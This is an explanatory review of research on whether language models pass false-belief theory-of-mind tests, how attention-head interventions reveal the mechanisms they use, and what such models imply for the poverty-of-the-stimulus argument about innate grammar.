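In one story, David stores wine in the garage and Marta moves it to the fridge. Suppose David is out when she moves it, and a model completes "David thinks the wine is in the" with "garage" at a probability of 0.30 and "fridge" at 0.10. Using natural logarithms, the log odds are log 0.30 − log 0.10, or about 1.10. A positive number means that "garage" is more probable, which is correct here. Now suppose David watches Marta move the wine, and the probabilities become 0.24 and 0.20. The log odds fall to about 0.18. The model's output has changed in response to what David knows, but "garage" is still more probable, which is now incorrect.

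This is why a model can be sensitive to a character's knowledge and still score badly. Of the 41 models, 14 were reliably sensitive, all in the right direction. Average accuracy was only 56.4 per cent. The best models were versions of OLMo 2 with 13 billion parameters (adjustable settings), which scored 74.5 per cent, the same as GPT-3. One of them had been trained only to predict text, so it is not open to the objection about GPT-3's extra training.

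Trott and colleagues also tested whether any model could account for the human answers. If a model's log odds captured everything that influenced people, they would predict people's answers just as well without the added information of whether David saw the wine move. For all 41 models, adding that information improved the prediction. The test is strict, because a model as accurate as people could fail it by making its mistakes on different passages. But people's answers also differed considerably more between the two kinds of story than any model's did.

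The gap in accuracy is less certain than the gap in sensitivity. Kouwenhoven and colleagues gave the same passages to the 13-billion-parameter OLMo 2 and corrected the probabilities for words that a model splits into pieces. Their results for the model at the end of its main training average 64 per cent, about ten points lower than the score in the other study. The choice of method or checkpoint (a saved stage of training) can apparently change a score by more than the eight points between the best model and people, so that gap is hard to interpret.

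### "Thinks" and "looks"

GPT-3 had shown an unexpected bias. On average across all the passages, it favoured the place where Sean had left the book after "Sean thinks the book is in the", and the place where the book really was after "Sean goes to get the book from the". Its answers after both phrases still depended on whether Sean had seen the book being moved. In 2026 Trott and colleagues looked for the same bias in people and found it. The odds that a participant would name the original place were nearly three times as high after "thinks" as after "goes to get".

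A likely explanation is that "thinks" hints that a belief is mistaken. A speaker who is sure that Bo went to the shop would normally say "Alex knows that Bo went to the shop". Choosing "thinks" suggests that the speaker is unsure, or knows that Bo did not go. Someone who has heard or read "thinks" in many such sentences could learn to associate it with false beliefs without reasoning about anyone's mind. People might instead work out why the speaker avoided "knows", which would require reasoning about the speaker's mind.

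Trott and colleagues conclude that the statistics of language could in principle explain the size of the verb effect in people, but not the effect of what the character knows. On their scale, the human verb effect was 1.02, close to the models' median of 1.08. But the models ranged from 11.67 in the same direction to 1.5 in the opposite direction, and almost any moderate human effect would fall within that range. Larger models also tended to show a stronger bias, so people would not have fallen in the middle of a different selection of models.

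The verb has a much greater influence on some models than on people. The 13-billion-parameter OLMo 2 in Kouwenhoven and colleagues' study gave these answers:

| What the character knows | Correct after "thinks" | Correct after "goes to get" |
|---|---|---|
| Did not see the move | 94% | 54% |
| Saw the move | 19% | 90% |

*Developmental Trajectories of Situation Modeling and Mentalizing in Transformer Language Models* (Rivière, Jones and Trott, 2026) also tested this model on the character who had moved the object. Marta put the wine in the fridge herself, so she knows where it is, but after "Marta thinks the wine is in the", the model still tended to favour the original place. Testing the model only on false beliefs, and only with "thinks", would have made it look almost perfect.

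Even so, the verb effect is a finding about people that researchers looked for because they had first seen it in a model. That makes it a better example of sharpening than anything the altered false-belief stories have produced so far. The human answers had been collected several years earlier, so a new experiment would be a stronger test. It could include children, since psychologists often ask them where a character "thinks" something is. If children share the bias, that wording makes false-belief questions easier for them and true-belief questions harder.

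### Six tasks instead of one

False-belief stories are a narrow basis for a claim about inferring mental states. Jones, Trott and Bergen (2024), in *Comparing Humans and Large Language Models on an Experimental Protocol Inventory*, gave GPT-3 and people a set of six psychology tasks they called EPITOME.

| Task | What it requires | GPT-3 | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| False belief | Predict where a character will look | 74% | 83% |
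| Recursive mindreading | Follow what Anne knows that Bob believes, up to seven levels | 73% | 85% |
| Short story | Explain the characters' feelings in a Hemingway story | 62% | 46% |
| Strange stories | Explain why someone said something not literally true | 83% | 86% |
| Indirect requests | Decide whether "it's cold in here" is a request | 50% | 62% |
| Scalar implicature (two experiments) | Decide whether "some" means "not all", given what the speaker has seen | 25% and 45% | 56% and 72% |

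GPT-3's scores did not differ significantly from people's on the short story, the strange stories and the indirect requests. But its result on indirect requests should not count as a success. In those stories, a speaker remarks on the cold while the heater is broken, and either knows it is broken or does not. A speaker who knows is probably just complaining. GPT-3 treated every remark as a request, so it got exactly half right. With only 16 pairs of stories, the researchers could not statistically distinguish this from the human score.

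Good reading comprehension seems to have helped GPT-3 with the questions about feelings in the Hemingway story. It answered all the ordinary comprehension questions correctly, which only a quarter of the participants did. That quarter averaged 57 per cent on the questions about feelings, and GPT-3 scored in the middle of the group.

The recursive mindreading task provides the clearest evidence that GPT-3 has particular difficulty reasoning about minds. GPT-3 did no better than chance beyond five levels of "Anne knows that Bob believes", but its accuracy did not drop on equally nested questions about other things, such as who has biology with whose sister. In all four tasks that varied what a character knew or believed, the variation affected people's responses in ways that GPT-3's answers did not capture. The battery therefore supports the earlier study's conclusion, but it is not entirely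 independent evidence, because it used the same version of GPT-3 and took its false-belief data from that study.

### Stronger models and more text

"Language is not enough" is a claim about the models tested. In the abstract of a talk at Rutgers University, Trott (2026) wrote that language statistics are "(currently) insufficient" to explain what people do. Later models have overcome one of the failures in EPITOME. In *LLMs achieve adult human performance on higher-order theory of mind tasks*, Street, Siy and colleagues (2024) found that GPT-4 matched adults overall on nested mental states and outperformed them at six levels of nesting. The reasoning models that de Haan and colleagues tested were nearly perfect on strange stories, and GPT-5 made no mistakes on them. However, *Understanding Large Language Models (2026)* cites a study in which GPT-4 scored about ten percentage points below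 people on every task.

These successes do not settle whether text alone is enough, because companies also trained the models in other ways. People rated GPT-4's answers during training, and reasoning models get rewards for solving practice problems. Such feedback might teach a model things about beliefs that predicting text would not. A fairer test would use a much larger model trained only to predict text, and researchers would need to be able to search its training data for the test stories.

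It is hard to guess how such a model would do, because accuracy may not keep rising with size at the same rate. Among the 41 models, it rose by about 8 percentage points with each tenfold increase in size, which suggests that a model ten times larger than the best would match people. But the best of seven other models that Trott and colleagues tried, most of them with about 70 billion parameters, scored only 73.4 per cent. A possible reason comes from Kouwenhoven and colleagues, who found that larger models did better on false beliefs but worse on true ones, as if they had learned a bias towards false-belief answers.

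If a text-only model did match people, the amount of text it needed would still matter, because a four-year-old cannot be learning by a method that works only with far more words than a child hears. A child hears roughly 3 to 11 million words a year, or 12 to 44 million by the age of four. GPT-3 was trained on more than 200 billion words, and OLMo 2's 13-billion-parameter model was trained on 5 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words), at least 50,000 times as much as the child hears.

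The models' failures count more heavily against the language account than their successes count for it, because the models had far more text than any child and still fell short. But a word in a training file probably teaches less than a word spoken to a child, so this argument isn't decisive. A child who hears "You said you fed the dog, but you didn't!" can also see the dog, the empty bowl and the angry parent.

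A larger network may also need less text. Rivière and colleagues found that neither size nor amount of text was enough alone. Models with up to 12 billion parameters stayed at chance after about 300 billion tokens, and a model with 1 billion parameters stayed there after 4 trillion. Yet the text-only GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters, scored above chance after training on an amount of text much closer to 300 billion tokens than to 4 trillion. The comparison is rough, because the models differ in other ways, and nobody knows how to compare their parameters with the connections in a brain.

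Researchers can also control what a model reads, which they cannot do with the language a child hears. Trott and colleagues suggest training models on different kinds of text, such as conversations and essays, to see which teach the most about beliefs. The same method could test the de Villierses' idea. Researchers could train one model on ordinary text and another on the same amount of text without complement sentences like "Miriam said that she baked the bread". They could then give both models the story about David and the wine, ending with "David goes to get the wine from the". If the second model did just as well, complements would not be necessary for learning the task from text, though they might still matter for children.

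## How models solve false-belief stories, and what that says about people

Training models on different kinds of text could show what a model has to read before it passes a false-belief test, but not how it works out the answers. Researchers can study that by changing a model's internal activity while it reads a story. Their results bear on an older dispute among psychologists and neuroscientists over whether people have machinery specialised for reasoning about minds or rely on general abilities that they also use for other things.

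A mechanism used only for reasoning about minds would not be enough to pass a false-belief test. Saxe (2006) points out in *The neuroscience of theory of mind* that a child who takes the test also has to follow the language, remember the events and give a response. Researchers disagree about whether people use such a mechanism in addition to these other abilities.

### Beliefs and photographs

In 1990 Deborah Zaitchik devised a test to compare how children reason about beliefs and about other things that can be out of date. In a typical version, Sally puts a marble in a basket, and someone takes a Polaroid photograph of the scene. While the photograph develops, Anne moves the marble to a box. The child has to say where the marble is in the photograph. The events are the same as in a false-belief story, but the question is about a photograph instead of a person's belief. If young children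 fail false-belief tests only because they do not understand minds, they should do better with photographs.

The children in Zaitchik's study did no better with photographs than with beliefs, and if anything slightly worse. But in several later studies autistic children did better with photographs, and some psychologists concluded that autism affects a mechanism specialised for reasoning about minds.

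*Testing the domain-specificity of a theory of mind deficit in brain-injured patients* (Apperly, Samson and colleagues, 2007) reviews several reasons for caution in comparing false-photograph and false-belief tests. Josef Perner objected that a "false" photograph accurately shows how things were, whereas a false belief is a mistake about how things are now. A child could therefore answer the photograph question by remembering the earlier scene and ignoring the present one. Children may also think the question is about the real marble rather than the photographed one. When Slaughter pointed to the photograph while asking, three- and four-year-olds did better with photographs than with beliefs. Their scores on the two tests were also uncorrelated, which is surprising if both depend on the same ability. Autistic children's advantage with photographs disappeared when James Russell and colleagues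 made the photographed scene less eye-catching.

### Brain scans and brain injuries

Saxe and Kanwisher (2003), in *People thinking about thinking people*, had adults read both kinds of story in a brain scanner. In one, John tells Emily that his Ford is a Porsche, and she believes him because she knows nothing about cars. In another, someone photographs an apple on a branch, and the wind blows the apple to the ground while the film is being developed. The temporo-parietal junction, an area towards the back of the brain where the temporal and parietal lobes meet, was more active during the belief stories on both sides of the brain, though later research has concentrated on the right. The area also responded more to stories about what people wanted than to stories about what they looked like, so it was not just responding to the presence of a person.

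People took slightly longer to answer the questions about photographs (2.8 seconds, against 2.6 for beliefs). Saxe and Kanwisher took this as a sign that difficulty did not explain the greater activity during the belief stories. Callejas, Shulman and Corbetta (2011) pointed out in *False belief vs. false photographs* that activity in the right temporo-parietal junction falls as people have to hold more in working memory. If the photograph stories are harder, the difference between the scans could come from low activity during those stories rather than any special response to beliefs.

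Callejas and colleagues gave the stories to 15 people, who read the photograph stories more slowly and made the most mistakes when asked what a photograph showed. People with better working memory answered more accurately, but only on those questions. The researchers did not scan anyone's brain, so they showed that their explanation was possible but not that it was correct. Their explanation also does not obviously account for the difference between stories about people's wishes and stories about their looks.

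Another reason for doubt is that, as Mitchell noted in 2008, the same part of the brain also responds when people redirect their attention in tasks that don't involve thinking about minds. *Distinct regions of right temporo-parietal junction are selective for theory of mind* argues in reply that two neighbouring regions do the two jobs.

Apperly and colleagues tested 11 people with brain injuries, using silent videos that avoid several of the problems with the photograph test. In the belief version, a woman looks into two identical boxes, one containing an object. While she is out of the room, a man swaps the boxes. She comes back and marks the wrong box, and the patient has to work out where the object really is. In the other version, the misleading clue is a photograph taken before the swap. The patient has to relate the photograph to the present situation, which answers Perner's objection.

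Four patients passed both the belief and photograph versions, and seven failed both. Three of the seven, who had damage around the left temporo-parietal junction, did well on similar videos that tested only memory and the ability to suppress a response. These three seem to have had trouble with misleading representations of any kind. But Apperly and colleagues point out that people may instead have a mechanism for reasoning about beliefs that they also use for photographs.

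### Changing what happens inside a model

Brain scans show which areas are active when a person answers a question about a false-belief story, but they don't show whether that activity produces the answer. Brain injuries can help show this, but researchers cannot choose where they occur. With a language model, researchers can change one part of the model's activity and see whether its answer changes. This method is called a causal intervention, and researchers also use it to study grammar.

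In *Language Models Solve a Classic Theory-of-Mind Task Using Domain-General Mechanisms*, Sahin, Webb and Frankland (2026) intervened on attention heads. A language model processes text in a series of layers, and each layer contains many attention heads, small components that pass information from earlier words to later ones. Alibaba's Qwen2.5-14B model has 48 layers with 40 heads each, or 1,920 heads in total.

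In one of the stories, Alice sees a food truck on Elm Avenue and drives off, and Bob then moves it to Juniper Lane. When she wants tacos, she will go to Elm Avenue. In a matching story, the truck starts on Juniper Lane and Alice watches Bob move it to Elm Avenue. She will again go to Elm Avenue, but this time she is right. The intervention has four steps:

1. Run the model on the first story and record one head's output at the end of the prompt, just before the model answers.
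2. Run the model on the second story, but replace that head's output with the recorded one.
3. Measure how far the model's preference moves from Elm Avenue towards Juniper Lane.
4. Repeat this for every head and for many pairs of stories.

If a head carries only the answer, moving its output into the second story should make no difference, because "Elm Avenue" is correct in both. But if the head signals that Alice's belief is out of date, moving its output should make the model favour Juniper Lane, where the truck used to be. That answer is wrong in both stories, so the model could not have copied it from the first one.

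The researchers calculated the score of each head as

score = [z(Juniper) − z(Elm)] with the replacement − [z(Juniper) − z(Elm)] without it,

where z is a logit, the raw number that a model assigns to a possible next word before it converts these numbers into probabilities. If the difference in brackets is −3 with the replacement and −5 without it, the head scores 2. To find the heads that retrieve the answer, Sahin and colleagues did the opposite. They kept Alice's knowledge the same in both stories and exchanged the places, so that only the answer changed.

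The two methods identified largely different heads. In Qwen, the heads that signal an outdated belief were mostly in layers 29 to 35, and those that retrieve the answer were in layers 36 to 46. When both the belief's status and the answer changed, the sum of a head's two scores predicted its effect with a correlation of 0.98 across the model. Google's Gemma-2-27B showed the same pattern.

### Alice, a photograph and a list

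Sahin and colleagues then replaced Alice with a photographer who takes a picture of the truck before or after Bob moves it. They also replaced the story with a few lines of Python code. If `a` is a list, `b = a.copy()` makes a separate copy that keeps its old contents when `a` changes, just as Alice keeps her old belief when she misses the move. The line `b = a` only gives the same list a second name, so any change to `a` also shows up in `b`, just as Alice's belief changes when she watches the move.

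Mostly the same heads in Qwen signalled an outdated belief, an outdated photograph and an outdated copy in code. With negative scores set to zero, the heads' scores correlated at 0.90 between beliefs and code, 0.85 between photographs and code, and 0.76 between beliefs and photographs. Beliefs and photographs had the lowest correlation even though both involve stories about the truck, which suggests that similar wording doesn't explain the overlap. However, these correlations depend heavily on a few heads, because most heads have little effect on the answer.

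A second experiment tested whether the heads carry the same signal in each task. The researchers took 22 of the heads that signal an outdated belief and measured how their average output differed between outdated and up-to-date photographs. They then scaled this difference and added it to the same heads' output while Qwen read belief stories. This moved Qwen's preference towards the other answer by 23.2 logits more than a random change of the same size did. The difference measured on belief stories moved it by 20.9, and the difference measured on code moved it by 15.6.

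Transfer between the other tasks was weaker. The table gives each effect as a percentage of the effect produced by the task's own signal.

| Task in which the answer shifted | Signal from beliefs | Signal from photographs | Signal from code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beliefs | 100% | 111% | 75% |
| Photographs | 68% | 100% | 23% |
| Code | 36% | 39% | 100% |

The three tasks therefore share part of a mechanism, but probably not all of it. The overlap also doesn't show whether Qwen learned a general mechanism and applied it to beliefs, or learned the mechanism from stories about people and reused it elsewhere.

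In the stories about beliefs and photographs, the outdated place is always mentioned first, so the heads might signal "first place" rather than "out of date". The code helps rule this out because the researchers could vary the answer's position separately. The heads' outputs varied mainly with whether the program had made a copy, and much less with position.

It is less clear how the signal affects the later heads. When Sahin and colleagues removed it from false-belief stories, the later heads attended more to the truck's current location than to its old one, as expected. But Qwen answered with the current location in only 5.3 per cent of cases. Adding the signal to true-belief stories changed the answer more often, with Qwen switching to the old location in 31 per cent of cases. Sahin and colleagues describe this part of their evidence as suggestive.

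The results also do not rule out heads that work only on beliefs. In Qwen, 49 heads had a statistically reliable effect when the status of a belief changed, but only 19 did when the status of a photograph changed, so at least 30 passed the test for beliefs alone. In Gemma, 38 heads passed for beliefs and 47 for photographs, which makes it doubtful that the difference in Qwen reflects a separate mechanism for beliefs. The researchers used only three story templates, about the truck, a woman who dyes her hair and a misplaced library book, and they ran the code and the steering experiments only in Qwen. Models might use a different method for stories with more characters, or stories in which a belief changes several times.

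### How a model looks up what a character believes

A model also has to track which belief belongs to whom. Prakash, Shapira and colleagues (2025) studied this in *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs*, using two of Meta's Llama models and the same version of Qwen. In one of their stories, Bob fills a bottle with beer, then Carla fills a cup with coffee. The question is what Carla believes the cup contains.

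The model gives each character, container and drink an internal label based on its order in the story, such as "first character" or "second drink". At the word "coffee", it stores the labels for Carla, the cup and the coffee together. When the question mentions Carla and the cup, the model uses their labels to find the matching drink label, "second drink". It then uses that label to look back at the story and retrieve the word "coffee". Prakash and colleagues call each such step a lookback.

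They tested this in the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 by transferring activity from another story, in which Carla fills her cup with tea before Bob fills his bottle, so the correct answer is "tea", the first drink. When they transferred the activity just before the answer from a late layer (after layer 56), the answer to the original story changed from "coffee" to "tea". Transferring it from layers 34 to 52 changed the answer to "beer". No one in either story believes that the cup contains beer, but beer is the first drink in the original story. At that stage the model was evidently carrying the label "first drink" and had not yet looked up the word.

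Prakash and colleagues instructed the models to answer "unknown" when a character could not know something. If the story says that Bob can observe Carla, a further lookback brings in information about what she did, and the model can answer that Bob knows about the coffee. The characters in these stories are either informed or uninformed, never mistaken. A model could use the same lookbacks to answer a question that isn't about belief, such as "What did Carla put in the cup?"

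The two accounts are compatible if they describe different steps. Sahin and colleagues suggest that the earlier heads determine whether the model should use old or current information, and that a lookback then finds the right words. In Alice's case, the signal that her belief is out of date would select the truck's old location, and the lookback would retrieve "Elm Avenue". Nobody has yet tested the whole sequence in one experiment.

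Steele, Wen and Han (2026), in *Belief-reality separation lives in routing over a shared value slot*, found a similar division of labour in models from three families. They used sentences such as "Anna believes the cup is blue. In reality the cup is red." The part of a model's activity that controlled its answer about Anna's belief had nearly as much control over its answer about the real cup. A separate signal at the end of the question determined whether the model answered with the belief or the reality. They report elsewhere that the same arrangement handles fiction and hypothetical situations, so it too seems general.

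*Mechanist* (2026) reports "belief heads" in two further model families, which appears to conflict with the Qwen result. The paper is named after an AI system that does research on other models, and the system found these heads by ranking heads by how much they mattered for questions about beliefs. The heads in Qwen would also have looked like belief heads by that method if Sahin and colleagues had not also tested them with photographs and code.

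### From the models to people

If a mechanism that also handles photographs and lists can solve false-belief stories, then a child or model that passes them need not have a mechanism specialised for minds. Sahin and colleagues found that Qwen relies partly on general-purpose components to solve these stories. To show that those components are enough on their own, researchers would have to disable any attention heads that matter only for beliefs and find that the model still passes.

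This does not mean that people use the general mechanism. People and models can give the same answers using different computations, and there are signs that they do here. Sahin and colleagues cite evidence that activity in the right temporo-parietal junction reflects what someone believes but not whether the belief is true. The earlier heads in Qwen do nearly the opposite. They signal that a belief is out of date but not what the belief is. People also learn in a different order from a model, since children have years of practice with other people's beliefs before they learn about Python lists.

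Psychologists had used the photograph test on children for more than thirty years before researchers gave it to language models. The work on models has not yet produced a new finding about people, but it does suggest how to look for one. The usual brain-scanning comparison subtracts activity during photograph stories from activity during belief stories. If people had a general mechanism for detecting outdated information, both kinds of story would engage it, and the subtraction would remove it from the results. Sahin and colleagues avoided this problem by comparing outdated with up-to-date information separately for beliefs and for photographs.

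Neuroscientists could do the same with people. Adults in a scanner would read stories about false beliefs, true beliefs, outdated photographs and up-to-date photographs, with the places swapped so that the answer did not reveal the kind of story. The researchers would match the stories for difficulty and memory load, as Callejas and colleagues recommend. They would then train a program to distinguish outdated from up-to-date photographs using brain activity, and test whether it could also distinguish false beliefs from true ones. They should search the whole brain, because the signal may not be in the temporo-parietal junction.

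If the program succeeded, that would suggest that people, like Qwen, use a common signal for beliefs and photographs. If it failed, but a second program trained on the belief stories could tell false beliefs from true ones, that would favour separate mechanisms. Scans alone could not show that the signal produces people's answers, so the researchers would also need to test patients like those Apperly and colleagues studied. A patient who failed the videos about beliefs but passed those about photographs would be good evidence for a specialised mechanism, but none of the eleven patients they tested did so.

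## Whether grammar must be innate

Linguists have an older dispute about whether people have specialised mental machinery for grammar. Noam Chomsky and the generative linguists who followed him describe a language as a system of formal rules for building sentences, and hold that children are born with some knowledge of grammar. Their best-known argument, the poverty of the stimulus, is that the speech children hear fits many grammars, yet children reliably learn the right one. Language models also learn grammar from examples, without anyone building a grammar into them. Some researchers conclude that Chomsky's argument has failed, and others that the models have no bearing on it.

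### Which "is" moves

To turn "The man is happy" into a question, an English speaker moves "is" to the front and says "Is the man happy?" Two rules would produce this question:

- the linear rule: move the first "is" in the sentence;
- the structural rule: move the "is" of the main clause.

If a statement has only one "is", both rules give the same question, so hearing thousands of simple questions doesn't help a child choose between the rules. The rules give different results for "The man who is tall is happy", where the first "is" belongs to the clause about the man's height. The linear rule produces "Is the man who tall is happy?" The structural rule produces the correct "Is the man who is tall happy?", but to use that rule a child has to treat "the man who is tall" as a unit.

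Hearing the correct question would show a child which rule is right, but Chomsky argued in 1971 that children may never hear one. Julie Legate and Charles Yang later estimated that such sentences make up less than 0.1 per cent of what adults say to children. A child who hears 3 million words a year, in sentences of about five words, could still hear up to 600 of them a year. Children seem to have little trouble with the rule. In 1987 Stephen Crain and Mineharu Nakayama got children aged three to five to ask questions of this kind. The children often repeated the moved word in its original place ("Is the man who is tall is happy?"), but they did not make the mistake the linear rule predicts.

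If what children hear fits both rules, something else must make them prefer the structural one. An inductive bias is whatever makes a learner prefer some generalisations over others that fit the same data. Someone who joins three points in a row on a graph with a straight line, when a wavy line would also fit, has a bias towards straight lines. Every learner needs some inductive bias, as both sides accept. Chomsky further claimed that the bias behind grammar is innate, specific to language, and so strict that children never consider linear rules. A language model could challenge this claim by learning the structural rule without such a bias.

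### Networks that had to choose a rule

In *Revisiting the poverty of the stimulus*, McCoy, Frank and Linzen (2018) tested whether neural networks would learn the structural rule or the linear one. They generated 120,000 sentences from a 66-word fragment of English. A marker after each statement indicated whether the network should copy it or turn it into a question. In training, the networks copied statements like "The newt who will sleep can confuse my yak" but never had to turn one into a question, and all the questions they saw fitted both rules. The researchers then asked for the missing questions and looked at the first word, which would be "can" (the main clause's auxiliary) under the structural rule and "will" (the first auxiliary in the statement) under the linear one.

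The researchers tried six network designs, each from 100 random starting points. Only three designs learned the linear rule, although later summaries attribute it to these networks generally. Two showed little preference, and one strongly preferred the structural rule. All six were more likely to choose the right word when the verbs agreed with their subjects ("the walrus does", "the walruses do"), because agreement is another clue to sentence structure.

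Even the successful design often made an error that no child in Crain and Nakayama's study made. It moved the right word but deleted the wrong one, turning "His newt who can giggle could swim" into "Could his newt who giggle could swim?"

Ahuja, Balachandran and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Syntax Without Planting Trees*, found that much depends on what a network has to predict. In the earlier work, training had rewarded the networks only for producing the right output. A language model has to predict every word, including the words of the statement. Take "My walrus does move the dogs that do wait", followed by the marker and the question. Counting punctuation, this makes a sequence of 21 items, s₁ to s₂₁, and training a language model minimises

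−[log p(s₁) + log p(s₂ | s₁) + … + log p(s₂₁ | s₁, …, s₂₀)].

The older method keeps only the last ten terms, which cover the question. Ahuja and colleagues compared the two methods, and three others, on a later version of McCoy's sentences. Transformers, the kind of network behind today's language models, followed the structural rule about 75 per cent of the time on average when trained by language modelling. Of the five networks trained from different random starts, some reached 100 per cent and others did much worse. No other method did as well on English questions, even when the researchers varied the size of the network. A recurrent network, the older type that McCoy and colleagues had used, also learned the structural rule once it had to predict every word.

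Their explanation is that a structural grammar is the simpler description of whole sentences, though not of the question rule alone. A structural grammar can describe a phrase like "the newt who will sleep" once and use it as either subject or object, whereas a linear grammar has to describe it separately for each position. Ahuja and colleagues used Bayes's rule to compare grammars for an easier task, in which a verb has to agree with its subject. They gave simpler grammars a higher starting probability, then adjusted it for how well each grammar predicted the sentences. Transformers tended to generalise structurally when the structural grammar came out as more probable, and failed to do so in a case where the linear grammar was more probable.

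The researchers also found both rules inside one network. Partway through training, it followed the structural rule on only 30 per cent of the test questions. Switching off some of its attention heads left a part that always followed the structural rule, and switching off others left a part that never did. A learner can therefore consider the linear rule and still come to favour the structural one. On Chomsky's account, children never consider the linear rule, and the errors that Crain and Nakayama recorded give no sign that they do.

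These experiments show that a bias can favour the structural rule without being specific to language. McCoy and colleagues acknowledged that this doesn't establish that children learn the rule without a language-specific bias. The networks also had an easier task than children in some ways, because they learned from tens of thousands of statements paired with their questions and went through the examples many times.

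### Models trained on as many words as a child hears

Since 2023 the BabyLM Challenge has invited teams to train models on at most 10 million or 100 million words. By the age of five, children have heard perhaps 50 million words and process sentences much as adults do. *BabyLM Turns 4 and Goes Multilingual* (Choshen, Cotterell and colleagues, 2026) announced the latest round, which adds Dutch and Chinese to English.

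The usual test, BLiMP, has 67,000 pairs of sentences. The two sentences in each pair differ in one point of grammar, and a model passes if it gives the grammatical one the higher probability. *A retrospective analysis on the use of LLMs to study infant syntax* (Bazin, Barberousse and Yvon, 2026) reports that the best models score 81 per cent after training on 10 million words and 86 per cent after 100 million. Individual people score about 90 per cent.

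These figures overstate how closely the models' learning resembles a child's. A model that goes through 100 million words ten times processes a billion words. The best model also learned partly by filling in blanks using the words on both sides, while a listener has only the words so far. Its developers also added text of their own, so only about a tenth of its training text was speech to children. Among models that only predict the next word, the best score was 75 per cent.

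BLiMP mostly covers common patterns, whereas Chomsky's argument is about rare ones. In *A Unified Assessment of the Poverty of the Stimulus Argument*, Yang, Bisazza and colleagues (2026) tested four patterns that linguists have used to make that argument. They trained models on a mixture of speech to children, other conversation, film subtitles and simple written text. The table gives the transformers' scores. Guessing would score 50 per cent.

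| Pattern | Example of an ungrammatical sentence | 10 million words | 50 million | 100 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions | "Did the man who read the book will leave?" | 55% | 54% | 52% |
| Islands (phrases that a question word cannot come out of) | "Who did he trust Jack after seeing?" | 68% | 76% | 82% |
| Reflexives | "The boy said the girl likes himself" | 53% | 62% | 73% |
| "Wanna" | "Who do you wanna laugh?" | 65% | 75% | 92% |

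The models got better at three of the patterns but made no progress on questions, Chomsky's own example. When trained on 100 million words, a much cruder model that only counts runs of up to five words scored 57.5 per cent on questions, more than the transformers did with the same amount of text. A score slightly above chance is therefore not evidence that a model has learned the structural rule. More text does eventually help. GPT-2, a 2019 OpenAI model trained on 40 gigabytes of text, scored 79 per cent on questions, and GPT-5.4 scored over 90 per cent on every type of item.

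Yang and colleagues also removed from the training text every sentence they could find that directly demonstrated the right answer, such as a correct question with two auxiliaries (verbs like "is", "can" and "will"). This made no consistent difference to the models' performance. Where the models succeeded, they must have learned from indirect evidence in other sentences. This counts against Chomsky's inference that knowledge of a rule must be innate if children lack direct examples of it.

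It is less clear whether speech to children is especially good for learning grammar. In Yang and colleagues' tests, Wikipedia taught questions better than their child-like text at every size, although they conclude the opposite. According to *BabyBabelLM* (2025), training on speech to children does not consistently improve grammar in English, French or German. But *Tree Transformers are an Ineffective Model of Syntactic Constituency* (2024) describes an experiment by Aaron Mueller and Tal Linzen in which models learned structural rules more easily if they were first trained on such speech. Bazin and colleagues suspect that children use something in this speech that the models miss. It may be the scene being talked about, though blind children learn grammar without seeing it.

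If children succeed because they have innate grammar, building some grammar into a model should help. Yang and colleagues tested this with models trained on 10 million words. They gave one model practice with nested brackets before it read any English, made another follow the grammatical structure of each sentence, and gave a third a short memory that gradually lengthened, as a child's does. The changes improved the models' grammar in general, but none consistently helped with the four patterns. This result doesn't refute nativism (the view that such knowledge is innate), because the researchers may have built in the wrong structure. But nobody has yet shown that innate grammar would close the gap between models and children.

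### What linguists conclude

In 2023 the psychologist Steven Piantadosi argued that language models refute Chomsky's approach to language, because they had learned grammar without innate rules and no program built on generative theory could use language nearly as well. He also held that the models themselves express theories of language. Critics often object that a trained model is nothing like a newborn's mind. Chesi (2025), in *A Conclusive Remark on Linguistic Theorizing and Language Modeling*, points out that a trained model corresponds to an adult who already knows a language, while a newborn corresponds to the untrained network together with its method of learning. Chesi, a generative linguist, still denies that the models' success refutes the generative approach.

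Roni Katzir replied to Piantadosi that the models have not learned the grammar that matters. Katzir, Nur Lan and Emmanuel Chemla tested networks on sentences like "Which report did you file without reading?" English speakers normally can't ask about something inside a phrase like "without reading", and this question sounds fine only because "file" is also missing its object. Networks trained on about 10 million words of conversation with children did hardly better than chance on such patterns. Jordan Kodner, Sarah Payne and Jeffrey Heinz replied that linguists might learn little even from a successful model, just as an ornithologist has little to learn from jet engines.

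The jet engine comparison supports Piantadosi's argument more than it seems to. A jet engine reveals little about how birds fly, but it would refute the claim that flight is impossible without flapping. The poverty of the stimulus argument likewise claims that learning grammar from the evidence a child gets is impossible without innate knowledge. Even a learner very unlike a human could refute that claim, but it would have to succeed with as little evidence as a child gets, and language models have not done so.

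Futrell and Mahowald (2026), in *How linguistics learned to stop worrying and love the language models*, reject both the view that language models make linguistic theory obsolete and the view that the models are irrelevant to it. They still regard the structures linguists have discovered, such as subjects and clauses, as real patterns in language, even if no innate rule corresponds to them. But they want to change the account of how people learn those structures.

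Futrell and Mahowald base their case on a surprising finding in machine learning. Researchers used to think that a learner needed a restricted range of hypotheses, or it would memorise its examples and fail on new ones. This supported the idea that children can learn a grammar only if most grammars are unavailable to them. In the late 2010s, researchers found that when they kept enlarging a network after it could memorise everything, its errors on new examples often began to fall again. Such a network can represent a wavy line through a set of data points, but training tends to lead it to a straight one. Futrell and Mahowald call this a soft bias, a preference among hypotheses that excludes none of them. They think children's biases may also be soft, and broader in origin than Chomsky supposed, though some could be innate and specific to language.

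The article appeared with 25 commentaries. In one of the most hostile, *Large language models are not about natural language*, Bolhuis, Moro and colleagues (2025) called the models "useless for linguistics". They argue that models analyse the statistics of strings of words, whereas the human mind builds hierarchical structures that determine meaning. They add that children need little input and go through stages when they use structures that the adults around them don't. They also object that models can learn languages no human community could speak.

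*You Can't Fight in Here! This is BBS!* (Futrell and Mahowald, 2026) argues that training on strings does not limit a learner to representing strings. People learn language from sound, and nobody concludes that they can represent only sounds. A grammar can also be both statistical and hierarchical. For example, it could state that a subject is a plain noun phrase like "the man" with a probability of 0.9 and one with a clause attached, like "the man who is tall", with a probability of 0.1. There is also evidence that models use structure in practice. GPT-2 nearly always gives "are" a higher probability than "is" after phrases like "the keys to the cabinet", even though the nearest noun is singular.

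This reply refutes the argument that models cannot, in principle, learn grammatical structure. It doesn't establish which structures a given model has learned, or answer the objections about how much text models need and the stages children go through. Katherine Howitt and Jeffrey Lidz pursue the objection about stages in their commentary. According to the University of Maryland's *Maryland responds on linguistics and LLMs* (2026), they argue that formal theory still explains the course of children's learning and the character of human languages better than models do.

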